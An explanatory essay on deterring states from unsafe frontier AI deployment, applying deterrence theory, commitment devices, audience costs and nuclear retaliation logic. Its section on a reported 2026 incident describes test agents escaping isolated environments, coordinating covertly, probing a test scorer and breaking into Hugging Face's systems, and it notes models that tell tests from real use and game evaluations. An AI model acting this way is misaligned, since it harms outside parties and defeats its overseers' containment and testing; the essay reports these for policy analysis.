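# Deterring states from unsafe AI deployment when retaliation is not credible

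## Unsafe deployment, deterrence and the conditions for it

Deterrence means discouraging another party, usually a state, from an act by making the act seem likely to fail or to do that party more harm than good. Governments have relied on it throughout the nuclear age to prevent invasions and missile attacks. In the 2020s some writers on AI policy began to ask whether it could also stop a country from deploying a dangerous AI system. They mostly have the United States and China in mind.

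In the rival AI deployment problem, a government learns that a rival will soon be able to deploy an AI system more powerful than any now in use. The rival's engineers have tested the system poorly, perhaps because they fear that someone else will deploy such a system first. The government thinks the system might upset the balance of power or do damage that its makers cannot contain. The government has three possible responses.

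One response is acquiescence, in which the worried government accepts that the rival will deploy and hopes for the best. This avoids a conflict but leaves every decision about safety to the rival. States have sometimes accepted serious risks this way. For example, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from getting an atomic bomb. For most small countries, acquiescence may be the only response available.

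Another way to prevent unsafe deployment is for the two governments to reach an agreement beforehand. They settle when and how the system may be deployed, which tests it must pass first and which uses are prohibited. Each side then has to believe that the other is keeping to the terms, which is hard when that means checking software running in a foreign data centre.

The worried government's remaining response is a coercive threat of sanctions, sabotage or, in the extreme case, military strikes if the rival goes ahead. It can make such threats without anyone's consent. But they can escalate into a conflict that neither side wanted, and the rival may not believe them.

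In practice the three mix. States often use threats to bring a rival to the negotiating table, and an agreement usually needs some consequence for breaking it. So the strength of the available threats matters even to someone who would much prefer a treaty. If the threats are weak, a state has to rely more on checking what its rival does and giving it reasons to comply.

### What counts as unsafe deployment

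Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. At present these are large models that can write software, carry out research tasks and operate computers over many steps with little supervision. Developers train and run them using computing power ("compute") from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. These data centres are large enough for satellites to photograph, whereas a trained model is a set of files that someone can copy.

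Unsafe deployment means putting a frontier AI system into use before anyone knows that its serious risks are under control. A deployment is still unsafe if the system turns out to be harmless but nobody had good grounds to expect that. Such grounds are getting harder to find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before deployment.

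"Use" includes use inside the developer's own organisation. The definition is this broad because, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Yet many company safety policies concentrate on tests before public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests make sense when the main risk of a product falls on the customer, but a model that writes the code for its successor, or has free access to a company's network, can do harm before it is released.

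For a foreign government, this means deployment has no clear date. A developer trains a model, tests it, lets a few engineers try it, lets more of them rely on it and then has it do part of the research. The public launch comes last, if at all. A government that waits for the launch to object will be too late, because the model is already in use by then. To object earlier, it has to say which of these small steps it forbids.

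A state trying to deter a rival from deploying AI unsafely also has to specify which harm it fears, because the deployment can lead to three quite different harms that call for different responses.

The rival's system may work as hoped and give it a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let one state dominate the others. The gain would be enormous, so the threatened punishment has to be very severe to outweigh it. Any response also has to come before the advantage is complete, because a state that dominates its rivals may be able to disarm them, leaving nobody able to punish it.

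The system may instead escape control and act in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. At worst this harms everyone, including the state that deployed it. No government wants such an outcome, so good evidence of the danger might persuade a state that a threat of sanctions would not. Punishment after a loss of control makes little sense, but other states can hope to deter the decision to risk one by deploying the system without adequate tests.

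The system may instead cause limited, survivable damage, such as a power cut, a data theft or a few days of chaos at a bank. The same governments will still be dealing with one another a month later, so they can demand compensation, impose sanctions or suspend cooperation. A rival will readily believe in these penalties because the state imposing them loses little. But they are far too small to prevent either of the graver harms, and before a deployment nobody can be sure which kind of harm it will cause.

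### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses, with reduced safeguards and in environments it had meant to seal off from the internet. Agents began getting out to the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems without any human directing them to do so.

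OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Many were stuck on unsolvable tasks, and the attack seems to have grown out of efforts to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

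These findings deserve some caution because the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The two accounts agree on the main events, but they are not fully independent, since the investigators worked from data that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators report that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

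The incident's damage puts it among the survivable harms, but the way it happened looks more like a small loss of control. The agents obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The incident is awkward for deterrence because the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it. It is also debatable whether a test counts as "use", though Hugging Face suffered the break-in either way.

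OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. One of its internal teams noticed message-board activity in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, and told the public the next day. A foreign government would have needed exceptionally good information to find out before the developer did. A threat from abroad could only have affected how much care the company or its government took beforehand, because it could not have influenced the agents directly.

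### Punishment, denial and the seven conditions

Theorists distinguish two ways of deterring an act. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains from the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. An army on the border deters an invasion by denial, because it can defeat the invader. A threat of economic sanctions deters by punishment, because the invasion might still succeed but the sanctions would leave the invader worse off than if it had not invaded.

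In AI, a state would be practising deterrence by denial if it could reliably sabotage a rival's training runs or keep the rival from getting enough chips. It would be practising deterrence by punishment if it threatened trade sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A strike on a data centre is denial if it ends the project. If the developer carries on with other machines elsewhere, the strike is only punishment, and any deterrent effect must come from the harm it causes.

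*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021), a review of the field by a RAND researcher, reports that most of the classic studies regard denial as more reliable than punishment. An attacker can plainly see forces that already stand in its path, but it may persuade itself that the defender will hesitate to punish it later, since doing so could lead to a wider war.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest attempt to apply this body of theory to AI. MIRI, a non-profit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, wrote it to assess a proposal for states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, and doubted that such threats would work. MIRI based its assessment on a checklist it drew up from Mazarr and other writers, which is useful whatever one thinks of the proposal.

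MIRI illustrates its terms with Taiwan. The unwanted act is a large Chinese attack on the island. The red line, the stated act that triggers a response, is the start of such an attack (here the line is only implied, since Washington keeps its policy deliberately ambiguous). The threat is American military intervention together with severe economic penalties. For a threat of this kind to succeed, MIRI requires seven things:

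1. The rival cannot carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line. If the line is public release and the rival can get what it wants by using the system internally, the threat misses its target.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line. It must detect a crossing accurately, and in time to do something about it. An invasion fleet is hard to hide, while a model that has started work inside a company gives few outward signs.
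3. The threatening state can communicate the line clearly. The rival has to know in advance what would trigger a response, and "no reckless AI" leaves far too much room for argument.
4. The threatening state's capability is credible. The rival must believe that it has the technical means to do what it threatens.
5. The threatening state's will is credible. The rival must also believe that it would go through with the threat despite the costs to itself, which depends on what those costs are and what it would gain by paying them.
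6. The cost exceeds the gain. The rival must expect to lose more from the response than it stands to win from the act, a tall order if the prize is a decisive advantage.
7. The rival responds to costs. Its leaders need not be perfectly rational, but they must weigh consequences when they decide. Leaders in a panic, or under heavy pressure at home, may not.

The historical record suggests that deterrence can work even when not every condition on this list is fully met. Mazarr points out that NATO deterred much larger Soviet armies for much of the Cold War, because a defender needs only enough strength to rule out a quick and easy victory. A shortfall in capability therefore weakens deterrence without eliminating it. A failure of monitoring looks more serious, because even strong forces are of no use to a state that cannot tell that its rival has deployed unsafe AI.

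Mazarr treats the attacker's motivation as the starting point for any judgement about deterrence, and the cases he cites are discouraging. Japan attacked a stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders believed the alternative was national ruin. When leaders think the alternative is worse than war, a heavier threat may only confirm their fears. A government convinced that its rival is about to win the race for AI might reason similarly.

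Scholars distinguish general deterrence, which discourages an act over years, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a particular act that is about to happen. Most classic studies find immediate deterrence more difficult, because by then the other side may have committed itself too far to back down. A government that learns its rival will deploy unsafe AI within weeks can attempt only immediate deterrence, and it would probably have to improvise. *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (Freedman, 2021) argues that deterrence works best when states have established unambiguous red lines over time and tied them to vital interests, and less well when they put threats together in a hurry for a one-off crisis. States had done little to establish such red lines for AI by April 2025, when MIRI wrote that, beyond export controls, it saw no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping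 a rival's progress.

A threat depends on a rival's beliefs about the threatening state's capability and will, and capability is easier to establish. The rival can count missiles and study past cyberattacks to form a fair idea of what the state is able to do, but it has to guess whether the state would act. Mazarr notes that aggressors have repeatedly convinced themselves that a defender would not respond, especially when the defender had promised to protect someone other than itself.

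## When a threat to retaliate is believed

The credibility of a threat is how likely the threatened state thinks the other side is to carry it out. A government that is fully determined to retaliate can therefore fail to deter a rival that misreads it, while a bluff may deter very well if the rival believes it.

### A threat that fails although the means exist

Suppose State A has a powerful, poorly tested AI system ready to deploy, and State B has threatened to retaliate if A deploys it. Both governments know that B has the means to retaliate. If A deploys, A gains 100 and B loses 80. If B then retaliates, A loses 150 and B loses a further 60, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them and A may respond to sabotage. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

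| What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A deploys, B does nothing | 100 | −80 |
| A deploys, B retaliates | −50 | −140 |

If A were certain that B would retaliate, it would hold back, since 0 is better than −50. But B chooses whether to retaliate only after A has deployed. By then B has already lost 80, and retaliating would raise its loss to 140, so it does better by doing nothing. A's government can work this out beforehand, so it ignores the threat and deploys.

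Governments are rarely so sure of one another. Suppose A thinks B will retaliate with probability c. A gains 100 from deploying whether or not B retaliates, but loses 150 if B does, so its expected gain is 100 − 150c. This is negative only when c exceeds 2/3, so A will still deploy if it thinks the chance of retaliation is 60 per cent. In general, the threat deters A only if c exceeds the gain from deploying divided by the punishment.

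The probability c covers every step from deployment to punishment. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B would notice the deployment, and an 80 per cent chance that B would then act, c is 64 per cent and the threat narrowly fails. The chance of B noticing could be much lower than 80 per cent for a system that starts work quietly inside a company.

B could threaten a worse punishment. One of 300 would lower the threshold to 1/3. Schelling (1960) remarks in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Larger threats often are harder to believe, because carrying them out usually hurts B more. And if A expects to gain more than it would lose from the punishment, as it might well from a decisive advantage, even a fully credible threat won't deter it.

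### Giving up the choice

B's threat fails because B remains free to do nothing. Schelling's remedy is for B to give up that freedom. He gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the man simply insists on his price, the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

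B could do the same by leaving a deposit of 70 with a neutral party, which B would forfeit if A deployed and B did not retaliate. If A deployed, B would then end up at −150 by doing nothing and at −140 by retaliating, so it would retaliate. A would know this and hold back, so B would not lose the deposit.

Schelling lists other ways to get the same effect. A government can hand the decision to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who would not suffer the other consequences. It can also make a response physically hard to avoid, for example by stationing troops in an attacker's path. He explains the logic with the term "last clear chance" from accident law. The threatening state commits itself so early and firmly that only its rival can still prevent the collision.

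All this works only if A learns of the commitment before acting and the commitment holds afterwards. The deposit might not hold, because its holder gets nothing if B retaliates. Once A has deployed and B is about to retaliate, the holder should therefore accept a small sum to cancel the arrangement. A and B would both gladly pay it, because retaliation would leave them 210 worse off between them. If A foresees this, it will deploy. Schelling suggests using a holder whose business depends on never renegotiating, but no court would enforce the deposit against B, and Schelling admits that nations have no simple, generally recognised way of binding themselves.

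A can also act before the other side makes its threat. Schelling thinks this is the best defence, because a threat cannot deter an act that has already happened. A company does this, perhaps without meaning to, if it starts using a new model for its own research while foreign diplomats are still drafting a red line.

B can stake its reputation without involving a third party because, as Schelling notes, a state can do so with the rival it is threatening. B can argue that if it gives way now, A will doubt its word in every later dispute, and that it would lose more from this than the 60 it would save. This argument works only if there will be later disputes. B most needs the pledge when the deployment would give A a decisive advantage, but the pledge is also weakest then, because B may have little bargaining left to protect.

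### Leaving something to chance

A government that nobody expects to start a war may still be able to create some risk of one. Schelling argues that this risk has to come from something neither government fully controls. If B merely announces that it "may" retaliate, it gains nothing, because the decision is still B's and A knows that B would prefer not to. But when both sides put their forces on alert, a false alarm or a panicking officer could start a war that no leader chose. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it and drown them both, the other will not believe him, but he can rock the boat until the other gets nervous.

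Schelling also shows that the smallest probability of punishment that deters a rival is 1/(1 + X), where X is the rival's net loss if punished divided by its gain if not. A would lose 50 if punished and gain 100 if not, so X is 0.5 and the minimum probability is again 2/3. Leaving retaliation on this scale to chance does not help B much, because B would need a mechanism that goes off two times in three.

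Threatening a risk of disaster helps more when the disaster is far larger than B needs to deter A. Suppose a crisis could end in a war in which each side would lose 2,000. Nobody would believe that B would start such a war on purpose over a loss of 80. But a 6 per cent risk of it gives A an expected loss of 120, which is more than A gains by deploying. Threatening only a risk also leaves B better placed if A deploys anyway. Schelling points out that a government that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war will probably avoid war, whereas one that has threatened certain war must start it or lose credibility.

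But B has to run the risk too. Suppose A has already deployed and B wants to force it to withdraw the system, which would restore the 80 that B lost. B could use brinkmanship, raising the risk of war step by step until one side gives in. A state's resolve is the highest risk it would accept rather than give in. B would accept about 4 per cent, since 4 per cent of the 2,000 it would lose in a war is 80, and A would accept about 5 per cent. If both knew these figures, B would have no reason to begin, because it would give in before A did.

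In practice each side has to guess how much is at stake for the other. A might fear that B really loses 150 from the deployment, in which case B would accept a risk of more than 7 per cent. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which neither state knows how resolved the other is. It finds that the more resolved state may not win, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. Part of the reason is that each state acts on what it believes about the other. If A is convinced that B is timid, A will not withdraw however determined B actually is, and B's determination may well bring both of them closer to war.

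Early models of brinkmanship left out military strength almost entirely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, included it by letting states trade military power against risk. One of his main results is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. By analogy, a B that looked determined might get A to deploy on a smaller scale, even if it could not prevent deployment. A more recent model, *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, adds that the danger of accidental nuclear escalation can give a state reason to spend either more or less on conventional forces. So there is no general rule that a better-armed B deters better.

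The percentages also make leaders look more alike than they are. Pauly and McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, argue that chance gives states leverage through differences between individual leaders in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. Two governments with the same stakes could behave differently in the same crisis because of who was in office.

### Audiences at home and payments in advance

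A leader's own public can take the place of the neutral party that held B's deposit. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for what leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. If B's leader would lose more than 60 this way, backing down becomes worse than retaliating, and the threat becomes credible.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each leader may attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on. A leader who does not intend to fight will want to back down early, while these costs are low, so each further day of confrontation is evidence that the leader is willing to fight.

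In Fearon's model, the military balance has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected that to be the democracy. If he is right, Beijing should find a public American threat about an AI deployment more credible than Washington would find a public Chinese one. But an autocrat can also face a domestic audience if members of the ruling elite can punish failure and foreign governments can see this. Statistics on military disputes suggest that democracies have no advantage over most autocracies in making their threats believed.

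A government can also spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Fearon calls this sinking costs, as opposed to tying hands, which means creating costs that the leader bears only if they back down. Because the money has been spent whatever happens next, spending it does not change B's later choice between −80 and −140. When this works, it does so by showing A what sort of government it is dealing with.

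Suppose A cannot tell whether it faces the B of the example or a more vulnerable B, which would lose 200 from the deployment but could undo 100 of that by retaliating, at a cost of 60. The vulnerable B would retaliate, because that cuts its loss to 160. If it conspicuously spends 90 beforehand and A holds back as a result, it loses only the 90 and is 70 better off. The ordinary B would not spend 90 to save 80, even if it were sure to fool A, so the spending convinces A that it faces the vulnerable B. However, this method helps only a state that was already willing to retaliate, whereas tying hands can make an unwilling state willing.

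Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares the two methods in a formal model. Leaders in the model never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than the other method does.

Many real measures cost money up front and also make a state more willing to carry out its threat. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and makes fighting more attractive by improving a state's chances in a war. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. A cyber unit trained to disable data centres would similarly cost money now and reduce the cost of retaliating later. If it cut B's cost from 60 to 10, B would still rather do nothing, but an audience cost of 11 would be enough to make it retaliate. A could not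 be sure whether B had built the unit to use it or only to look willing to retaliate.

Laboratory experiments provide some evidence that costly signals work. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two methods to Fearon's two. A state can commit itself to costs that it will bear in instalments, or incur costs that it may be able to reduce later. In his experiments, all four methods could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This is encouraging for governments that can only send low-cost signals, although experimental participants have much less at stake than a government deciding whether to risk sanctions.

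### Does a record of keeping threats matter?

The reputation argument assumes that governments judge a threat by how the state making it has behaved in the past. Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this on German decision-making in the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. If reputation mattered, each retreat should have made the next threat less believable. Press found that German leaders believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany.

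The Berlin and Cuban crises of 1958 to 1962 seem to fit the same pattern. The Soviet Union kept making threats and backing down, yet its credibility with American and British officials rose. These officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

Critics think this method is biased against finding that reputation matters. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reply that leaders who talk mostly about an opponent's forces and resolve may still be influenced by its past behaviour, since they must base their estimate of its resolve on something. Their own statistical study, *Revisiting Reputation*, found that states which had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones. They also discuss contrary research by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain on American crises since the Second World War, which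 found that the success of a threat did not depend on whether the United States had followed through on previous ones.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different stages of a dispute. Press and Pfundstein Chamberlain look at crises that have already begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo look at whether a dispute starts at all. The difference matters because, as Fearon (2002) explains, governments choose whether to enter a crisis, so the historical cases are not a random sample. A state with a fearsome reputation deters many challengers and mostly faces those who are unusually determined. Its threats may then fail quite often in the crises that do occur, and the record of those crises would omit the challenges its reputation prevented.

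No state yet has a record of retaliating against another's AI deployment. On Press's view this hardly matters, because A will look at B's present capabilities and stakes. The opposing view is that the first case would set expectations for later ones, which would give B a reason to retaliate even at a loss, though B could not be sure that A would see it that way. On either view, A would look closely at the 60 that B would lose by retaliating, and B would probably gain more credibility by reducing that loss than by pointing to its firmness in an unrelated dispute.

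### Do publics punish empty threats?

The evidence on audience costs is split by method. In survey experiments, researchers describe an imaginary crisis to members of the public, vary what the president says and does, and ask whether they approve. Michael Tomz ran the best-known one in 2007 and found that people thought worse of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out. He also tested whether a president can choose the size of this penalty. According to Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Tomz found that the penalty is larger if the country backs down after fighting has begun, but found no evidence that a president can control its size before then. This is a problem for B, which wants to raise its penalty above 60 before anything has happened.

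In Trager's own survey experiment, approval after a crisis depended partly on the parties of both the president and the voter, so a foreign government trying to estimate the penalty would have to follow B's domestic politics quite closely.

Historians have found much less evidence of audience costs. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found none, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*. In the crises since 1945, leaders have usually avoided clear threats because they thought them unwise. Their publics have cared more about the policy itself than about whether it matched the leader's words, and threatened authoritarian governments have not interpreted democracies' threats as the theory assumes.

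Both may be right. If leaders are punished for empty threats, sensible ones will avoid making them, and we will rarely see the punishment. But the record would look much the same if the punishment were trivial. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) tries to get around this by estimating the audience cost with a model of repeated crises fitted to data on disputes. In the model, countries also consider the future, and one may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. A government that expected the same quarrel over the next AI model a few months later would have less reason to accept it.

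The historians' observation may matter more here than the dispute about its cause. If leaders habitually leave themselves a way out, A will seldom face a threat that really commits B to retaliating.

### When nobody believes the threat

A public threat can also make the rival's leader less willing to give in. In *A Preference for War*, Trager presents evidence that belligerent language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed, which pushes the other side's leaders towards war. Suppose A's leader would lose 40 at home by visibly yielding to B. Holding back is then worth −40 to A instead of 0, and B's threat deters A only if c exceeds 140/150, or about 93 per cent. If A's leader would lose more than 50 by yielding, even certain retaliation would not deter A.

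A threat that fails leaves B worse off than if it had made none. B would have lost 80 if it had kept quiet. Suppose instead that it has made a public threat, its leader will incur an audience cost of 40 for backing down, and A deploys anyway. B now loses 120 if it backs down and 140 if it retaliates, so it backs down and loses 40 more than it would have without the threat.

With an audience cost of 70, the outcome is more dangerous. Backing down would leave B at −150, so B retaliates and ends at −140, while A ends at −50. B's commitment was real, and if A had believed it, A would have held back and neither side would have lost anything. A might have missed the signal or dismissed it as political rhetoric.

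Schelling observes that at this point both governments want to undo the commitment, since the threat can no longer deter anything and carrying it out will only hurt them. But they disagree about how, because each way out favours one of them, and B has to find a way out that does not look like surrender. He warns that they may fail even though both want to undo the commitment.

B can at least estimate how likely A is to heed a threat before making it. With an audience cost of 70, B loses nothing if A heeds the threat and 140 if A does not. If B says nothing, it is certain to lose 80. The threat is therefore worth making only if B thinks there is at least a 43 per cent chance that A will heed it.

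## Assured retaliation applied to AI deployment

B's threat in the last section failed because carrying it out would only have added to B's losses. Nuclear retaliation would also add to the retaliating country's losses, yet fear of it has helped to limit conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two states can inflict unacceptable damage on the other even after absorbing its attack, so neither gains by striking first. Whether the same reasoning could stop an unsafe AI deployment depends on whether its premises hold in that case.

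### Why nuclear retaliation deters

Assured retaliation requires some of the attacked state's weapons to survive the attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses a single boat could still lose its cities.

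The attack must also be unmistakable, and the victim must know who launched it. American satellites detect the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles, and other sensors pick up nuclear explosions. Early-warning systems have given false alarms, but nobody would mistake the destruction of several cities for an accident.

To deter an attack, retaliation has to do more damage than the attacker could gain. Nuclear weapons meet this condition easily, since hardly any gain is worth losing a country's main cities.

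Lastly, the attacked state has to be likely enough to retaliate. Its threat needs very little credibility, even though its leaders could no longer save anyone by carrying it out. By the last section's rule, a gain of 100 and a nuclear punishment of 10,000 put the threshold at a 1 per cent chance of retaliation, and no attacker could be 99 per cent sure that a devastated country would not retaliate.

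Some governments have also arranged for retaliation that does not depend on their own survival. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Union had a system, Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if an attack wiped out the national leadership.

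### The premises and the three harms

Suppose B threatens nuclear retaliation if A deploys an unsafe AI system. On the day A deploys, B's forces are intact, because a deployment destroys nothing by itself. But the deployment is hard to identify, since even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Whether the remaining premises hold depends on the harm the system causes.

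If the system gives A a decisive advantage, B's forces may not stay intact for long. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using features of AI chips to back up promises between states, describes how a state with an early lead could use its AI to develop better AI and other technologies. Eventually, laggards could not catch up, and their nuclear and conventional deterrents would no longer work.

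At first B would have suffered no harm, so it would have to start a nuclear war over a forecast. By the time the harm was clear, B might have lost its weapons or its confidence that they would reach their targets. B might be both sure enough to act and still able to act only very briefly, or never. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the Cold War became fairly stable only after a long period of developing strategic concepts, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces. He argues that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

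If the system escapes control, B can still punish A, but A is now a victim too and the system keeps running. A nuclear strike would add to the damage and might kill the engineers best placed to contain the system. B might not know whom to blame, since a system that spreads through computers in many countries could look like an attack by some government.

A threat to punish loss of control also does little to deter A from deploying. Suppose A puts the chance of losing control at 1 per cent. Even if losing control were certain to bring a punishment of 2,000, the threat would lower A's expected payoff by only 20, while deployment adds 100. B could instead threaten to punish the deployment itself, regardless of the outcome, but it would then be threatening war over an act that A believes has a 99 per cent chance of not leading to a loss of control.

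If the harm is limited, assured retaliation fails because B lacks the will to carry it out. B would not destroy A's cities over a power cut or a data theft, since A would destroy B's cities in return. In a nuclear war, a threat of retaliation needs very little credibility to deter, because a country that has lost its cities might do anything. B's threat lacks even that much credibility, because a country that has lost its electricity for a day still has almost everything to protect.

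### Attacking before deployment

B could avoid acting too late by attacking A's data centres before A deploys. But this would be a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. B would be starting the war, and A would have surviving forces and a reason to retaliate. Assured retaliation would therefore help protect A's AI project from B.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. American restraint in the 1940s supports their doubts. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet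 Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy recalls that leaders in Washington thought the public would not tolerate an attack and did not want to be seen as aggressors.

Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Brundage, who is more worried than they are, argues that a state which believed a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information.

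That fear might make A more cautious, but it might also lead A to hide its project and hurry. To make the threat more believable, B would have to convince A that it would start a nuclear war over a system nobody has yet used.

### Whether the leader would dominate

A state that trails in AI but whose nuclear forces survive would still have a last resort against the leader, and deploying first would gain the leader less than a decisive advantage.

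Those who expect domination think AI systems will first take over most labour, including scientific research. Huge numbers of these systems working together will then speed up economic growth and invention, and the resulting wealth and technology will bring military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays attracted attention in Washington, extends this argument to nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

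Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, would dominate the losers. They picture AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, where a state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. Domination may require a very large lead, and they give several reasons why such a lead would be difficult to get and keep.

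Catching up may be easier than moving ahead, because followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Most experts rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-point scale, where five means secure against the best-equipped state attackers. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories have to build however clever the designs are. Finally, a rival that saw itself falling behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's project. This reason is weaker than the others, because it assumes the rival would carry out the kind of attack whose credibility is in doubt.

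One objection is that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no government controlled the resulting AI. Their argument might persuade A that its gain is less certain than it thought, but it would do little to reassure B.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put their doubts into a table of payoffs. Supporters of racing think a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, and 0 if only its rival races. Because a lead may not bring domination, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet racing is never the worse choice in their revised table. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore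 also needs the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

None of these considerations is conclusive, but they do show that a lead can be large without being decisive. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage has let the United States force a nuclear-armed opponent to give way on matters the opponent cares deeply about.

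### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways for a state to escape nuclear retaliation. It could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that remain. They think AI will help with each, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation.

Submarines are the hardest targets because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern boats are quiet enough to disappear in the background noise. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for surface wakes. But the defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers and jam or sabotage sensors near its own coast.

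Missile trucks are more exposed because AI is good at searching huge numbers of satellite images for a known shape. The defender also has cheap countermeasures here, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster trucks. A country can adopt these even if its AI is worse than its rival's.

Missile defence also favours the attacker. The United States would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling among cheap decoys at about 20 times the speed of sound. The system now under discussion in Washington might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's.

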